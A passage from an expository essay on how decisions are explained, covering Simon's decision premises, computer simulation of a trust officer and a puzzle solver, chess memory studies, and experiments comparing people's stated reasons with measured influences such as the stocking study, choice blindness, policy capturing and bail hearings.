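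The planners' rule explains each of their allocations quite well. It also helps explain why leaving the memory business had become the obvious choice for the top managers. They may never have had the rule in mind when they made that choice, but by then the rule had changed the facts they were reasoning from. Burgelman had to follow the company's decisions over several years to find this out. Someone who interviewed the top managers about their final decision would probably have heard about prices and foreign competitors.

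### Software as a supplier of premises

Simon expected computers to supply premises too. According to *Making Choices Rational*, he hoped they would make managers' information more relevant, not just more plentiful, and break vague problems down into well-defined ones. Many organisations now buy software for this purpose.

Suppose the regional office replaces the ranger's form with a program that scores each culvert from its age, its repair history and the traffic on the road above. An engineer there gets a list of the ten with the highest scores. If she accepts the list, the program has supplied her with the factual premise that these culverts most need repair. It has also narrowed her alternatives, since she won't consider the other thirty. The developers counted traffic but not fish, perhaps without ever discussing fish, so she will tend to put a busy road ahead of a blocked trout stream,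 as if someone had told her that roads matter more.

The score absorbs uncertainty much as the ranger's ticks did. The official could have telephoned the ranger to ask which culverts worried him, but the engineer may have only a number. If the program learned its scoring from past repairs, its developers may not be able to tell her much more. Some developers also train language models on principles they have written, so a person who asks such a model for advice may receive premises from people she has never heard of.

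*Making Choices Rational* argues that this software treats deciding as an individual's calculation of the most efficient means to an end, and that organisations which use it may come to decide in that way. It also cites a warning about "algorithmic isomorphism": if many organisations rely on systems that learned from the same pooled data, their practices may grow more alike. A mistaken premise could then appear in all of them at once, and no office would notice it by comparing itself with the others.

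The article looks for these assumptions in management literature, software advertising and commercial tools. These sources are good evidence of what premises vendors offer, but they don't show what people do with them. The engineer may repair the ten culverts in order of score, or she may ignore the list, repair the ones the ranger complained about, and enter the scores as her reason because the form requires one. If the ranger complained about the same ten, even someone sitting beside her could have trouble telling whether she had followed the scores or the complaints.

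## Simulating the decider and recording thought aloud

Simon tackled cases like the engineer's by turning an account of how someone decides into a computer program. The programmer writes down the premises the person is thought to use and the procedure for using them, runs the program on the problem the person faced, and compares its steps and choices with the person's. In his Nobel lecture, Simon said that case studies of decisions in organisations were still at the "natural history stage" of science, and that simulation was perhaps the nearest thing to a method for getting theory out of them.

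A programmer can't be as vague as someone writing prose. A writer can say that the engineer "takes complaints into account", but a programmer has to decide whether a complaint adds three points to a culvert's score or moves the culvert to the top of the list. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, wrote in a 1963 essay that simulation guarantees "sufficiency and completeness" because a program won't run if the programmer has forgotten something (quoted in Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025, *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*).

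A program that simulates a decider can run without matching how the person decides, because it needs only some instruction for every step. If the programmer doesn't know how the engineer chooses between two culverts with equal scores, he may have the program take them in alphabetical order, and it will still run.

Simon and his colleague Allen Newell began with problems that have a clear solution. Their General Problem Solver, a program from the late 1950s, worked with three kinds of goal: to turn one thing into another, to reduce a difference between them, and to apply an operation. Suppose a man has a piano in the street and wants it in his flat upstairs. The difference is height, and carrying the piano upstairs would reduce it. But the piano won't go round the bend in the stairs, so he can't apply that operation yet. His new goal is to make the piano narrower, so he takes off its legs.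 The same steps would also work for proving a theorem. People who make decisions for a living also rely on a lot of knowledge about their field, so a program that imitates one of them has to contain that knowledge too.

### A trust officer and his stocks

Geoffrey Clarkson, a doctoral student at Simon's university, wrote such a program for his thesis, published as *Portfolio Selection* (1962). The program simulated a bank's trust investment officer, who invested money that the bank held for other people. Clarkson interviewed the officer and his colleagues, went through the histories of past accounts, and recorded the officer thinking aloud as he chose investments.

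The program that came out of this had three stages:

1. It kept a list of companies suitable for investment, grouped by industry, with figures such as each company's dividends and growth in earnings.
2. It used information about the beneficiary to set a policy for the account, somewhere between seeking growth and seeking income.
3. It went through industries that suited the policy, tested the companies in each one, bought shares in one that passed, and moved on until it had spent the money.

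As an example of the third stage, suppose a widow needs income from her account, and the list has three food companies. Company A's yearly dividend is 2 per cent of its share price, company B's is 4.5 per cent and company C's is 5.2 per cent. A simple program might satisfice, as the nurse did in signing the lease on flat B, by taking the first company that yields at least 4 per cent. It would reject company A and buy company B without looking at company C.

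Clarkson tested his program on four accounts for which the officer had chosen stocks in 1960. The program chose 29 stocks for them, and 24 of these matched the officer's choices. If the officer and the program each chose seven stocks per account from a list of 80, choosing at random would produce about 0.6 matches per account on average (7 × 7 ÷ 80), or two or three across all four. The program also matched the officer's choices more closely than the simpler selection rules Clarkson compared it with.

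The result is impressive, but how impressive depends on which simpler rules the program beat. A cautious officer probably has favourites, so a rule of buying whatever he bought for his last similar client might predict his choices very well. That rule would not explain why he liked those companies, however. The test was also small, covering only four accounts, all from one man. Simon could accept relying on one man because he expected different people to use different premises, and simulating an officer at another bank might require a different program.

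### What a match proves

Suppose a second program excludes every company that yields more than 5 per cent, because a company in trouble often has a low share price, which makes its yield look generous. The program then buys the company with the highest yield among the rest. From the three food companies, it also buys company B. If the officer bought company B for the widow, both programs have matched his choice.

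Each program therefore shows that its premises and procedure are sufficient, meaning that someone who used them would have made this choice. Neither program shows that its premises and procedure are necessary, because the other reached the same choice without them. But if a simple program produces the officer's choices, it disproves the claim that no simple set of rules could produce them.

More cases help separate the two programs. If company C came first on the list, the first program would buy it, while the second would still buy company B. But however many cases a program matches, other programs will match them too, as with Kripke's plus and quus. This difficulty is practical as well as logical. From the 1960s, psychologists such as Lewis Goldberg found that they could often predict experts' judgements quite well by adding up a few scores with fixed weights, even when the experts described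 their own reasoning as far more complicated.

A programmer can test whether a program needs a rule by deleting it. If the program starts buying the wrong stocks without its dividend test, the program needs that test. This doesn't show that the officer uses the test too, since he might reach the same results another way, such as by remembering which companies his older clients had been happy with.

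The two programs also differ in their steps, since the first never checks company C. If the officer reads out company B's yield, says it is high enough and turns to the oil companies, the first program describes his thinking better. Clarkson therefore counted matching stocks and also compared his program's steps with the recordings of the officer. He judged that the steps had a good deal in common with the recordings, though such similarity is harder to measure than the number of matching stocks.

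### A man solving a puzzle aloud

Newell and Simon relied heavily on such recordings, which they called protocols. In *Human Problem Solving* (1972) they analysed one from a man working on a puzzle in which each letter stands for a different digit:

DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

The experimenter had told him that D is 5. The table shows some of his early remarks, with the step that each one suggests.

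| What he said | Step | What he could now take as given |
|---|---|---|
| "each D is 5; therefore, T is zero" | Adds the right-hand column | T is 0, with 1 to carry |
| "Two L's equal an R" | Moves to the next column | R depends on L |
| "Of course I'm carrying a 1" | Brings in the carried 1 | R is the last digit of L + L + 1 |
| "R has to be an odd number" | Draws a conclusion | R is 1, 3, 7 or 9 |

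He then looked at the left-hand column, where D and G add up to R. Since D is 5 and R is odd, he concluded that G had to be even. He noticed that he might also have to carry a 1 into this column, which would make G odd, but said, "I think I'll forget about that for a minute." The solution, 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970, does carry a 1 into this column, and G is 1.

For a while he worked from a premise that he knew might be false, which nobody could have learned from his final answer. The record also suggests rules that a program could use, such as "when you find out something about a letter, look for another column that contains it." Newell and Simon wrote a set of such rules for him and compared the steps the rules would produce with those in the record.

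The comparison depends on how the coder interprets the remarks. "Two L's equal an R" is not quite true, and the coder has to decide whether the man had forgotten the carried 1 or just hadn't mentioned it yet. A coder who already has a program in mind may read its steps into an ambiguous remark. Researchers can reduce this risk by fixing the coding rules beforehand and having a second person code the same transcript without knowing what the program does.

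### When to trust what people say

Many psychologists distrusted protocols because they sounded like introspection, which had fallen into disrepute decades earlier. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that psychologists were already relying on what people said. In an ordinary experiment, a person says "yes" or gives the answer to a problem, and the experimenter records it as a hard fact. Ericsson and Simon argued that researchers need a theory of how people produce a report, just as a physicist who weighs something needs at least a rough theory of the balance.

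In their theory, people can report what they are attending to, which they hold for a short time in short-term memory. What happens next depends on what the experimenter asks for:

- **Saying what is already in words.** The officer mutters "four and a half per cent" as he reads the figure.
- **Putting something else into words.** He pictures a falling line on a price chart and says that the shares have been dropping.
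- **Selecting or explaining.** The experimenter asks him to mention only the risks he notices, or to give a reason for each purchase.

Ericsson and Simon held that talking changes the course of someone's thinking only when the instructions require information that the person would not otherwise have attended to. The first two kinds of report don't require such information. A request for reasons may, since the officer might have bought the shares without thinking of a reason and now has to find one. He may then start to choose shares that are easier to defend.

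If someone waits until December to ask the officer how he picks stocks, the officer will have forgotten most of what he thought in March. He may piece together an answer from the few purchases he remembers, or describe how a sensible officer would do it. Ericsson and Simon noted that researchers often ask such general questions after a long series of trials, when they could have asked what the person remembered of one trial. They thought the inaccurate reports that critics had collected came from asking people about things they had never attended to.

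A detailed report is also better evidence than a bare claim. Suppose an experimenter asks someone whether she broke a problem into smaller goals. She can easily say yes without remembering anything about it. If she immediately names a particular goal that fits the problem and her other behaviour, it is much harder to explain how she could have done so unless she had used it. Ericsson and Simon compared relying on the bare claim to asking people to raise their hands when they have solved a problem, which no researcher would settle for when they could ask for the solution.

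The conditions are that the person speaks about a particular case, while thinking about it or very soon afterwards, and reports what she had in mind without having to interpret it. Even then, she may leave things out. If the officer doesn't mention a company's debts, he may not have considered them, or he may have glanced at the figure and moved on before he could speak.

These conditions also suit some decisions better than others. Ericsson and Simon later argued that researchers can reproduce many everyday skills, such as typing and understanding a text, away from their usual social setting and study the thinking involved. Little is lost when researchers do this with an officer who chooses stocks alone at his desk, but it is harder with a committee whose members wait for each other to speak.

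### What a chess master sees

A more serious difficulty, which Ericsson and Simon pointed out, is that people's thinking becomes automatic as they repeat a task, leaving them fewer intermediate steps to report, or none. Experienced people may therefore be the least able to report their premises, although they have learned more of them than beginners have.

Chess was a good place to study this. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that masters spend their time on good moves, while weaker players work out the consequences of bad ones. The masters didn't consider more moves or look noticeably further ahead. Masters could also look at a position for five seconds and then put nearly all the pieces back on an empty board.

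Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated this experiment with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. A partition hid the position again after five seconds. They used positions from the middle and the end of real games, and later added some from a book of puzzles, none of which came in the middle of an exchange of pieces.

| Positions from real games | Master | Strong amateur | Beginner |
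|---|---|---|---|
| Middle game, 24 to 26 pieces | About 16 correct | About 8 | About 4 |
| End game, 12 to 15 pieces | About 8 correct | About 7 | About 4 |
| Puzzles | 81% correct | 49% | 33% |

When the experimenters put the same pieces on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared. All three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. So the master had remembered real positions well because he knew the arrangements that come up in them, not because he had a better memory in general.

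Chase and Simon thought that the chess master saw the board in "chunks", familiar groups of pieces that he could remember as single items. To find the chunks, they filmed the players and timed the placement of each piece. In a separate task, the players copied a position that stayed in view. Pieces that a player put down after one glance usually followed each other within two seconds, so when players rebuilt a position from memory, Chase and Simon treated a longer pause as the border between two chunks. Pieces within a chunk tended to defend each other, stand next to each other or share a colour, while pieces on either side of a long pause had few more of these relations than chance would produce.

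The master's first chunk in a middle-game position contained 3.8 pieces on average, compared with 2.6 for the amateur and 2.4 for the beginner. He produced 77 chunks in 14 positions, and more than three-quarters were of three types: chains of pawns, the usual arrangements around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour. This method revealed premises that the master probably couldn't have described, because he took them in too quickly.

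The master remembered 7.7 chunks per middle-game position, while the others remembered between 5 and 6. This did not fit the idea that everyone can hold about the same number of chunks, which predicts that the master would remember bigger chunks but no more of them. Chase and Simon suggested that he might organise chunks into larger structures, or that he filled some gaps by working out where pieces usually stand. They could not tell which explanation was right because the study had only one master.

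Chase and Simon thought a "modest vocabulary" of chess patterns, all variations on half a dozen types, would be enough for their player. But in the same year, Simon and Kevin Gilmartin used a computer simulation of chess memory to estimate that a program would need tens of thousands of patterns to remember positions as well as a master. The figure usually given is 50,000. The psychologist Dennis Holding thought this was too many. He would be right if a master could use one stored pattern wherever it appeared on the board. In *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, Gobet and Simon tested this by showing players mirror images of real positions. The players remembered these less well, which suggests that a pattern on the left and its reflection on the right are separate items in memory. Gobet and Simon concluded that 50,000 was about right.

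The figure depends on the design of the program as well as on the players. It is an estimate of how many patterns a memory like the program's would need to do as well as a master. If masters store positions differently, they might do as well with fewer.

### Intuition as recognition

Simon concluded that intuition is recognition. A doctor looks at a child's rash and says "measles" before she has time to reason about it. On Simon's account, the rash is a cue that gives her access to what she has learned about measles, much as a friend's face brings his name to mind. She doesn't know how she got the answer, because she is aware only of the result of recognition. A chess master likewise sees a familiar weakness near the king, and an attack that has worked against it before comes to mind. Simon's *Explaining the Ineffable* (1995) returned to intuition, together with insight and inspiration, as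 subjects for artificial intelligence.

If this is right, an intuitive decision has premises like any other. The master takes it as given that a certain kind of position allows a certain kind of attack. He learned this from thousands of games and may never have put it into words. To explain his move, a researcher would name the pattern and what the master associated with it.

The chess experiments support only part of this. They show that a master recognises patterns in positions, but the players had to remember the positions, not choose a move. Chase and Simon believed that good moves come to mind through the same quick perception. This is plausible, since de Groot's masters thought about good moves from the start. Still, a master might use stored patterns to remember positions but choose his moves some other way.

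### Polanyi and Dreyfus

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist who turned to philosophy, would have objected to the idea that a researcher can write down what the master knows. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, we can pick out a friend's face from a thousand others without being able to say how. Polanyi thought that in such cases we rely on details, such as the nose and eyes, while attending to the whole. A pianist who starts to attend to her fingers may lose track of the piece.

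Simon could accept nearly all of this. Even if someone can't describe her knowledge, someone else may be able to. Feigenbaum and Simon had developed a program called EPAM, which learns to recognise things by sorting them through a series of tests. It might check whether a word begins with a certain letter, and then whether it ends with another, until it reaches a stored item. It can name the item without describing the tests. A person who recognised things this way would know more than she could tell, but a psychologist could still discover the tests.

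Polanyi also argued from the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side turns the handlebars to that side, and a physicist can write a formula that relates the curve he follows to his speed and how far he is leaning. The cyclist doesn't know the formula, and learning it would not help him ride. A program that chose the same moves as a master might likewise fit his play without being what guides it. EPAM shows only that recognition by a series of tests is possible. To answer Polanyi, Simon would need evidence that people go through something like those tests, so the pauses and mistakes of real players matter more to his case than the program's success.

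Hubert Dreyfus (1992), an American philosopher, attacked the simulation of thought more directly, in a book first published in 1972. He criticized the use of a protocol from a chess player whom Newell and Simon had studied. The player began by noticing that his opponent's rook was undefended, and then worked through the moves that might take advantage of it. Dreyfus argued that the important part was the first step, when the player "zeroed in" on the rook, and that only the later calculation looked like the working of a program.

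This seems right as a criticism of protocols, and Chase and Simon themselves wrote that a master's perception is too fast for him to describe accurately. But their theory of chunks is an attempt to explain how a player zeroes in, so it may supply the missing part.

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later argued, in *Mind over Machine* (1986), that only beginners follow rules. A learner driver changes gear at a set speed, whereas an experienced driver responds to the whole situation and no longer uses the rule, even unconsciously. As evidence, they had the chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read aloud to him about once a second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The addition left him very little attention for working out moves, so he was probably choosing them in some faster way.

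But pattern recognition is also fast, so Simon would have expected Kaplan to play well. Simon and the Dreyfus brothers disagreed about whether a master recognises a position by its parts. Simon thought a master picks out familiar groups of pieces, each linked to stored information, and that a programmer could write these links as rules of the form "if this pattern is present, consider that move". The Dreyfus brothers thought a master sees the whole position as similar to others he has known, without breaking it down into features.

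The pauses in the memory experiment favour Simon, since a master who remembered positions only as wholes would have no obvious reason to put the pieces back in small groups. But the master in the experiment complained that he couldn't get the "sense" of a position taken from the middle of an exchange. His complaint seems to fit Dreyfus's view better, and it may be connected with the larger organisation that Chase and Simon suspected but had not measured.

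Suppose a chess master attacks the king and says only, "I just saw it." A program that recognises the weakened pawns in front of the king and chooses the same attack shows that noticing those pawns would have been enough to choose it. To find out whether he did notice them, an experimenter could show him the same position with one of the pawns moved back and see whether he still attacks. If he does, he may have based the attack on something else, such as the rook on the other side of the board.

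## Comparing stated reasons with measured influences

An experimenter can measure how a pawn's position influences the chess master's decision by moving the pawn and seeing whether he still attacks. If she also asks him why he attacked, she can compare his answer with her measurement. Psychologists have made this comparison in two ways. Some change one feature of a situation, see whether people choose differently, and ask for their reasons. Others fit a statistical model to many decisions by one person, then compare each piece of information's weight in the model with the weight the person claims to give it. Researchers have since used both methods on language models.

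### Four identical pairs of stockings

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The share of people who chose each pair rose from left to right (12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent), according to their fuller 1978 account. Nobody mentioned position when giving reasons, and when the interviewer asked whether it had affected their choice, nearly everyone said no.

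*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) sets this result beside several others. In one experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. On average, pairs like this one doubled the share of students who gave the expected word, here "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still remember the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

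People also reported influences that had no measurable effect. In another experiment, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Readers found the extract just as moving without the description, but 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had made the extract more moving.

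Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause such a choice, using theories they share with those around them, rather than by remembering what caused it. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there.

If this is right, people should explain their own choices no better than an outsider. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job. Versions of the file differed in five ways, including whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers made four judgements about her and said how each of the five things had affected each judgement. Other people, who had not seen the file,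 guessed what the effects would be.

The table gives correlations, where 1 means that two sets of figures rise and fall together exactly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Judgement | Readers' reports and the actual effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy with clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

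The readers were very accurate about intelligence, presumably because everybody knows that a good academic record makes a person seem intelligent. The outsiders' guesses about intelligence were also accurate, with a correlation of 0.98 with the actual effects. On the other three judgements, both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that an accurate report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

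A report based on a common theory can still be a faithful explanation, since common theories are often right. If the permit clerk refused an applicant for being late, he doesn't care how she knows that this was her reason. But if her answer comes from a theory he also holds, he could have worked it out himself.

### From a group to a person

Suppose 100 students have learned the pair "ocean" and "moon", and 20 of them name Tide. About 10 of the 20 would have named it anyway, so for them, "My mother uses Tide" may well be the right explanation. The other 10 named it because of the word pair. The experiment therefore shows that some of the explanations left something out, but not which ones.

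The same is true of the stockings. If position had made no difference, about 13 of the 52 people would have chosen the right-most pair, and about 21 did. Some of those 21 were probably right to say that position hadn't affected them. In the study of the job applicant, each reader saw only one version of the file, so the "actual effect" of the coffee is a difference between two groups of readers. The coffee could have affected one reader a lot and another not at all. Critics who reanalysed that study found signs that its readers did have some access to what had influenced them.

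An influence may also work together with the stated reason. A student might need both the word pair and the memory of his mother's laundry to think of Tide. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that their subjects may often have been right that something else mattered more. They also admitted that they had mostly picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so we can't use their results to estimate how often people misreport their reasons in ordinary life.

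### Whether position was a premise

The nurse who took flat B might honestly have denied that the order of the viewings influenced her, because she had reasoned only from rent and travel. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, defend the people who chose stockings in a similar way, and credit the argument to earlier critics, Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller.

People tended to examine the stockings from left to right. Suppose a person compares each pair with the one before and switches to the new pair if it seems no worse. With identical stockings, this rule would lead her to the right-most pair. She would still be right to say that she was thinking about quality, because position affected only the order of her comparisons. To show that she was unaware of how she chose, the interviewer should have asked whether she compared the pairs one after another.

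This defence relies on a rule that nobody observed people using. Anyone who saw the stockings as identical and applied the rule strictly would have taken the last pair, but 60 per cent of people took another. At best, only some people followed the rule, or people followed it while imagining differences in quality. If a woman chose the last pair because she thought it was sheerer, her premise was false but operative, and her explanation was faithful, but it was not faithful if she thought of sheerness only when the interviewer asked for a reason. The record of her choice and her answer would be the same in both cases.

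*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, argues that the stocking study is wrongly held against introspection, because introspection is supposed to tell us about the process of deciding, while sceptics have tested whether people know what caused that process. On this view, a woman could accurately describe how she compared the stockings without knowing why the comparison came out as it did. This seems a fair defence of introspection, but it helps less with explaining the choice, because the explanation may need the cause that introspection misses.

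Newell and Shanks also report that in later studies, people predicted the influences on their own choices better than observers did, contrary to Nisbett and Wilson's strongest claim. They think there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence, but agree that it is only as good as the measure of what people know about their own thinking. They think the mind's structure makes it likely that some information guides behaviour without people being able to report it.

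### Switching the photograph

An experimenter can avoid the problem of group averages by arranging for a reason to be false of a particular person. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues did this with a conjuring trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed the person the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. For three pairs, he used a hidden card to hand over the other photograph instead.

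Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, counted 354 of these switches. People noticed 13 per cent of them at once, and no more than 26 per cent when the count included those they reported only afterwards. They were no better at noticing when the two faces were less alike. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

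People who had missed the switch explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Some of their reasons mentioned a feature that only the new face had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they chose her for her dark hair. Dark hair can't have been an operative premise in that person's choice, and we know this without comparing groups.

Other reasons fitted only the original face, as when one person said she had chosen a solemn woman because the woman was smiling. These people seem to have remembered something about their real choice while holding the wrong photograph. Many reasons were too general to assign to either face. A person who praises "her nice eyes" after a switch may be making the reason up, or may have liked the eyes in both photographs.

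The researchers also compared the reasons people gave after a switch with those they gave when they got the right photograph. Independent raters found the two sets equally confident, emotional and detailed, so these qualities do little to help an observer tell a real reason from an invented one. This doesn't show that the reasons people gave for their actual choices were invented too. Someone who gets the photograph she chose can rely on both it and her memory, because they agree. After a switch they conflict, and most people seem to have trusted the photograph.

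Further experiments have supported the result. A second study of faces by the same group, with 80 people, had a detection rate of 27.5 per cent. The group later switched jams and teas after people had tasted or smelled them, and people noticed no more than a third of the switches. McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, applied the method to investments and pensions. They conclude from the earlier experiments that many people miss a switch even after allowing for their attention to and involvement in the task.

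### Half an hour on one choice

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, thought people might do better with a different kind of question. They repeated the experiment with 30 students, but for one of the three switched photographs they put the card face down and interviewed the student before letting her look at it. The interviews lasted 17 to 45 minutes.

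The interviewer asked the student to go back to the moment when she first saw the two photographs, then asked what happened next, where she looked first and how she looked at them. He never asked why she had chosen the face. If she began to generalise about the sort of face she liked, he brought her back to this choice. One student recalled imagining how the woman would react if he said hello. Another had kept the first face in mind and mentally laid it over the second.

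After an interview, the students detected 20 of 25 switches (80 per cent), either when they turned over the card or when they thought about it later. Without an interview, they detected 16 of 48 (33 per cent), close to the Swedish result when people had unlimited time to choose.

This large difference shows that people who miss the switch often still have some memory of the choice. But the interviews differed from the ordinary trials in several ways at once. The students spent much longer on the face, tried hard to picture it, and could not see the wrong photograph meanwhile. The interviewer also knew which cards had been switched. Petitmengin and colleagues checked the transcripts to make sure that he had not described the missing face, but they could not detect nonverbal cues, such as an encouraging look, from transcripts.

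Noticing the switch shows that a student remembers which face she chose, but not that she knows why she chose it. If she says she liked the shape of the mouth, the experiment doesn't independently measure how much the mouth influenced her choice. To measure that, the experimenter would have to show her many faces with different mouths and see which she preferred.

### Fitting weights to a record of decisions

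Policy capturing does something like this with any decision a person makes repeatedly. Suppose a head teacher rates four job applicants out of 100. For each applicant, she has a mark out of 10 for a trial lesson and another for their academic record.

| Applicant | Lesson | Record | Her rating | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 82 | 80 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 70 | 72 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
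| D | 4 | 4 | 50 | 48 |

The two applicants who taught well have an average rating of 76, and the other two have an average of 52. Four extra marks for the lesson are therefore worth 24 points, or 6 points a mark. The two applicants with good records average 68 and the others 60, so four extra marks for the record are worth 8 points, or 2 points a mark. This gives a simple model:

Rating = 16 + (6 × lesson) + (2 × record)

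The model's ratings are all within two points of hers. Both marks vary by the same amount, so the lesson counts three times as much as the record. To match the model, she would have to divide 100 points into 75 for the lesson and 25 for the record. If she says she gives them 50 each, her stated weights differ from her fitted ones.

Real studies need many more cases, since a few odd ratings could change the weights in an example this small. They also use linear regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that minimize the model's overall error. The weights describe how she treated these applicants. If all four had taught equally well, the lesson would not have influenced her choice among them, however much she cared about teaching.

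### A good fit with the wrong process

The psychologist Paul Hoffman warned in 1960 that a model of this kind can reproduce a person's judgements without describing how the person makes them. He called such models "paramorphic", a word from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures.

The head teacher may not have reached her ratings the way the model does. Suppose she starts every applicant at 50 and adds 20 for a good lesson. She adds 12 for a good record if the applicant can teach, but only 4 if he can't, because she thinks knowledge is of little use to a teacher who can't explain it. This procedure gives exactly her four ratings. The model's figure of 2 points per mark is an average of these two policies and leaves out her premise about when knowledge is useful.

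Lewis Goldberg's *Man versus Model of Man* (1970) showed that a model can differ from the person it is based on and be more accurate. Twenty-nine clinicians had judged from personality test scores whether each of 861 patients was neurotic or psychotic. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the scores to each clinician's judgements, then used it to judge the patients. Most of these models matched the patients' actual diagnoses slightly more often than their clinicians did.

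The usual explanation is that a clinician has a fairly sensible policy but applies it inconsistently, perhaps because he is tired or still thinking about the previous patient. The model applies his policy the same way every time, so it gives the wrong explanation of his judgement when he departs from that policy. If the model predicts "neurotic" and he said "psychotic", the reason is something the model leaves out, perhaps his tiredness.

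The weights may also matter less for accurate diagnosis than they seem to. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan found in 1974 that models with randomly chosen weights did about as well as models of the judges, provided that each piece of information counted in the right direction. But because models with quite different weights can make similar predictions, a model that predicts a clinician's diagnoses well may not show what the clinician relied on.

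### Stockbrokers, doctors and flight instructors

In 1972, Paul Slovic and two colleagues asked 13 stockbrokers to judge shares from eight pieces of financial information and then say how much weight they had given each. According to Newell and Shanks, the correlation between the brokers' stated weights and those fitted to their judgments was only 0.34. People in such studies tend to overstate how much they relied on minor information and understate how much they relied on one or two main pieces. The more experienced brokers tended to describe their weights less accurately. Thirteen people are too few to establish this, but it fits Ericsson and Simon's view that people have less to report as they gain practice.

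Part of the gap between stated and fitted weights may come from how brokers interpret the question. A broker who says that a company's profits are very important may mean that they matter for share prices, not that they had much effect on his own ratings. He also gives his weights once, at the end, from memory, while the fitted weights come from every judgement he made.

The choice of cases can also make measured influences differ from stated reasons. Researchers who want to separate two influences often make up cases in which the two vary independently. Suppose a doctor treats being overweight and having high blood pressure as much the same warning, because her patients usually have both or neither. Given made-up patients who have only one, she may use whichever she happens to notice. A model of her decisions will then give each a moderate weight, though she reasonably says that both are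 very important to her.

People do better when they only have to recognise their own policy. Clare Harries and colleagues had 32 doctors decide on treatment for 130 made-up patients, each described by 13 facts such as age and cholesterol level. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts of fitted weights, including their own, and picked the three that looked most like theirs. Their own chart was among the three 48 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance, so they knew something about how they had weighed the facts.

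Stated reasons also match measured influences better when people are asked sooner. David Lagnado and colleagues had people learn to make predictions from several clues, and asked after every prediction how much they had relied on each clue. Their answers agreed well with the fitted weights and distinguished strong clues from weak ones fairly early in the task. The extra questions did not change how accurate their predictions were.

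A third approach is to let people describe their policy in their own way, as 19 flight instructors did in structured interviews for a study by Ikomi and Guion. For 12 of them, the policy they described predicted their judgements better than the fitted weights did. In studies that asked for numerical weights, fitted weights had nearly always predicted new judgements better than stated weights. So part of what looks like poor self-knowledge may be the difficulty of turning a policy into percentages. The head teacher could easily say that a record matters more if the applicant can teach, but couldn't express this by dividing up 100 points.

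### A short list of checks in the bail courts

Some people may use a fast-and-frugal tree instead of weighing information. Such a tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions in which at least one answer to each question leads straight to a decision. The permit clerk's two checks formed a tree of this kind.

In 2003 the psychologist Mandeep Dhami published a study of more than 300 bail hearings in two London courts. The magistrates had to decide whether to release a defendant unconditionally or do something stricter, such as impose conditions or keep him in custody. She found that three questions described the decisions in one court well:

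1. Did the prosecution oppose bail or ask for conditions?
2. Had an earlier court imposed conditions or custody?
3. Had the police imposed conditions or custody?

If the answer to any of these was yes, the tree predicted a strict decision; otherwise, it predicted unconditional bail. When tested on hearings Dhami had not used to build it, the tree predicted decisions better than a model that weighed all the information. The tree leaves out factors that magistrates were legally expected to consider, such as how serious the offence was and whether the defendant had strong ties to the area.

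The tree gives some support to the conclusion that the magistrates copied other people's decisions while believing that they were weighing the evidence, but it has the same weakness as Hoffman's weighted sums. The order of the questions makes no difference to the result, as with the permit clerk's checks. A magistrate who gave each "yes" a point, and was strict with anybody who had at least one, would have made the same decision as the tree in every case. Dhami's result counts against only one way of weighing everything, so the magistrates may still have added up the evidence in some other way.

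The prosecution's request may also be a proxy for the facts behind it. Prosecutors presumably oppose bail more often when the offence is serious and the defendant has failed to turn up before. A magistrate who considered those facts for herself would often agree with the prosecutor, so the tree would predict her decisions without describing her reasoning. To tell whether she is following the request or the facts, we need cases in which the facts don't support the request. Magistrates see few of these, but a researcher can invent some. Dhami and Peter Ayton had earlier given magistrates made-up cases and found that a similarly simple rule described many of the magistrates' decisions well.

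If a magistrate considers nothing after the prosecutor's request, asking her to weight the facts of the case by dividing 100 points among them will make her seem not to know how she decided, because she never used such weights. She might answer correctly if asked what she looked at first and whether she needed anything else.

### What people report well and badly

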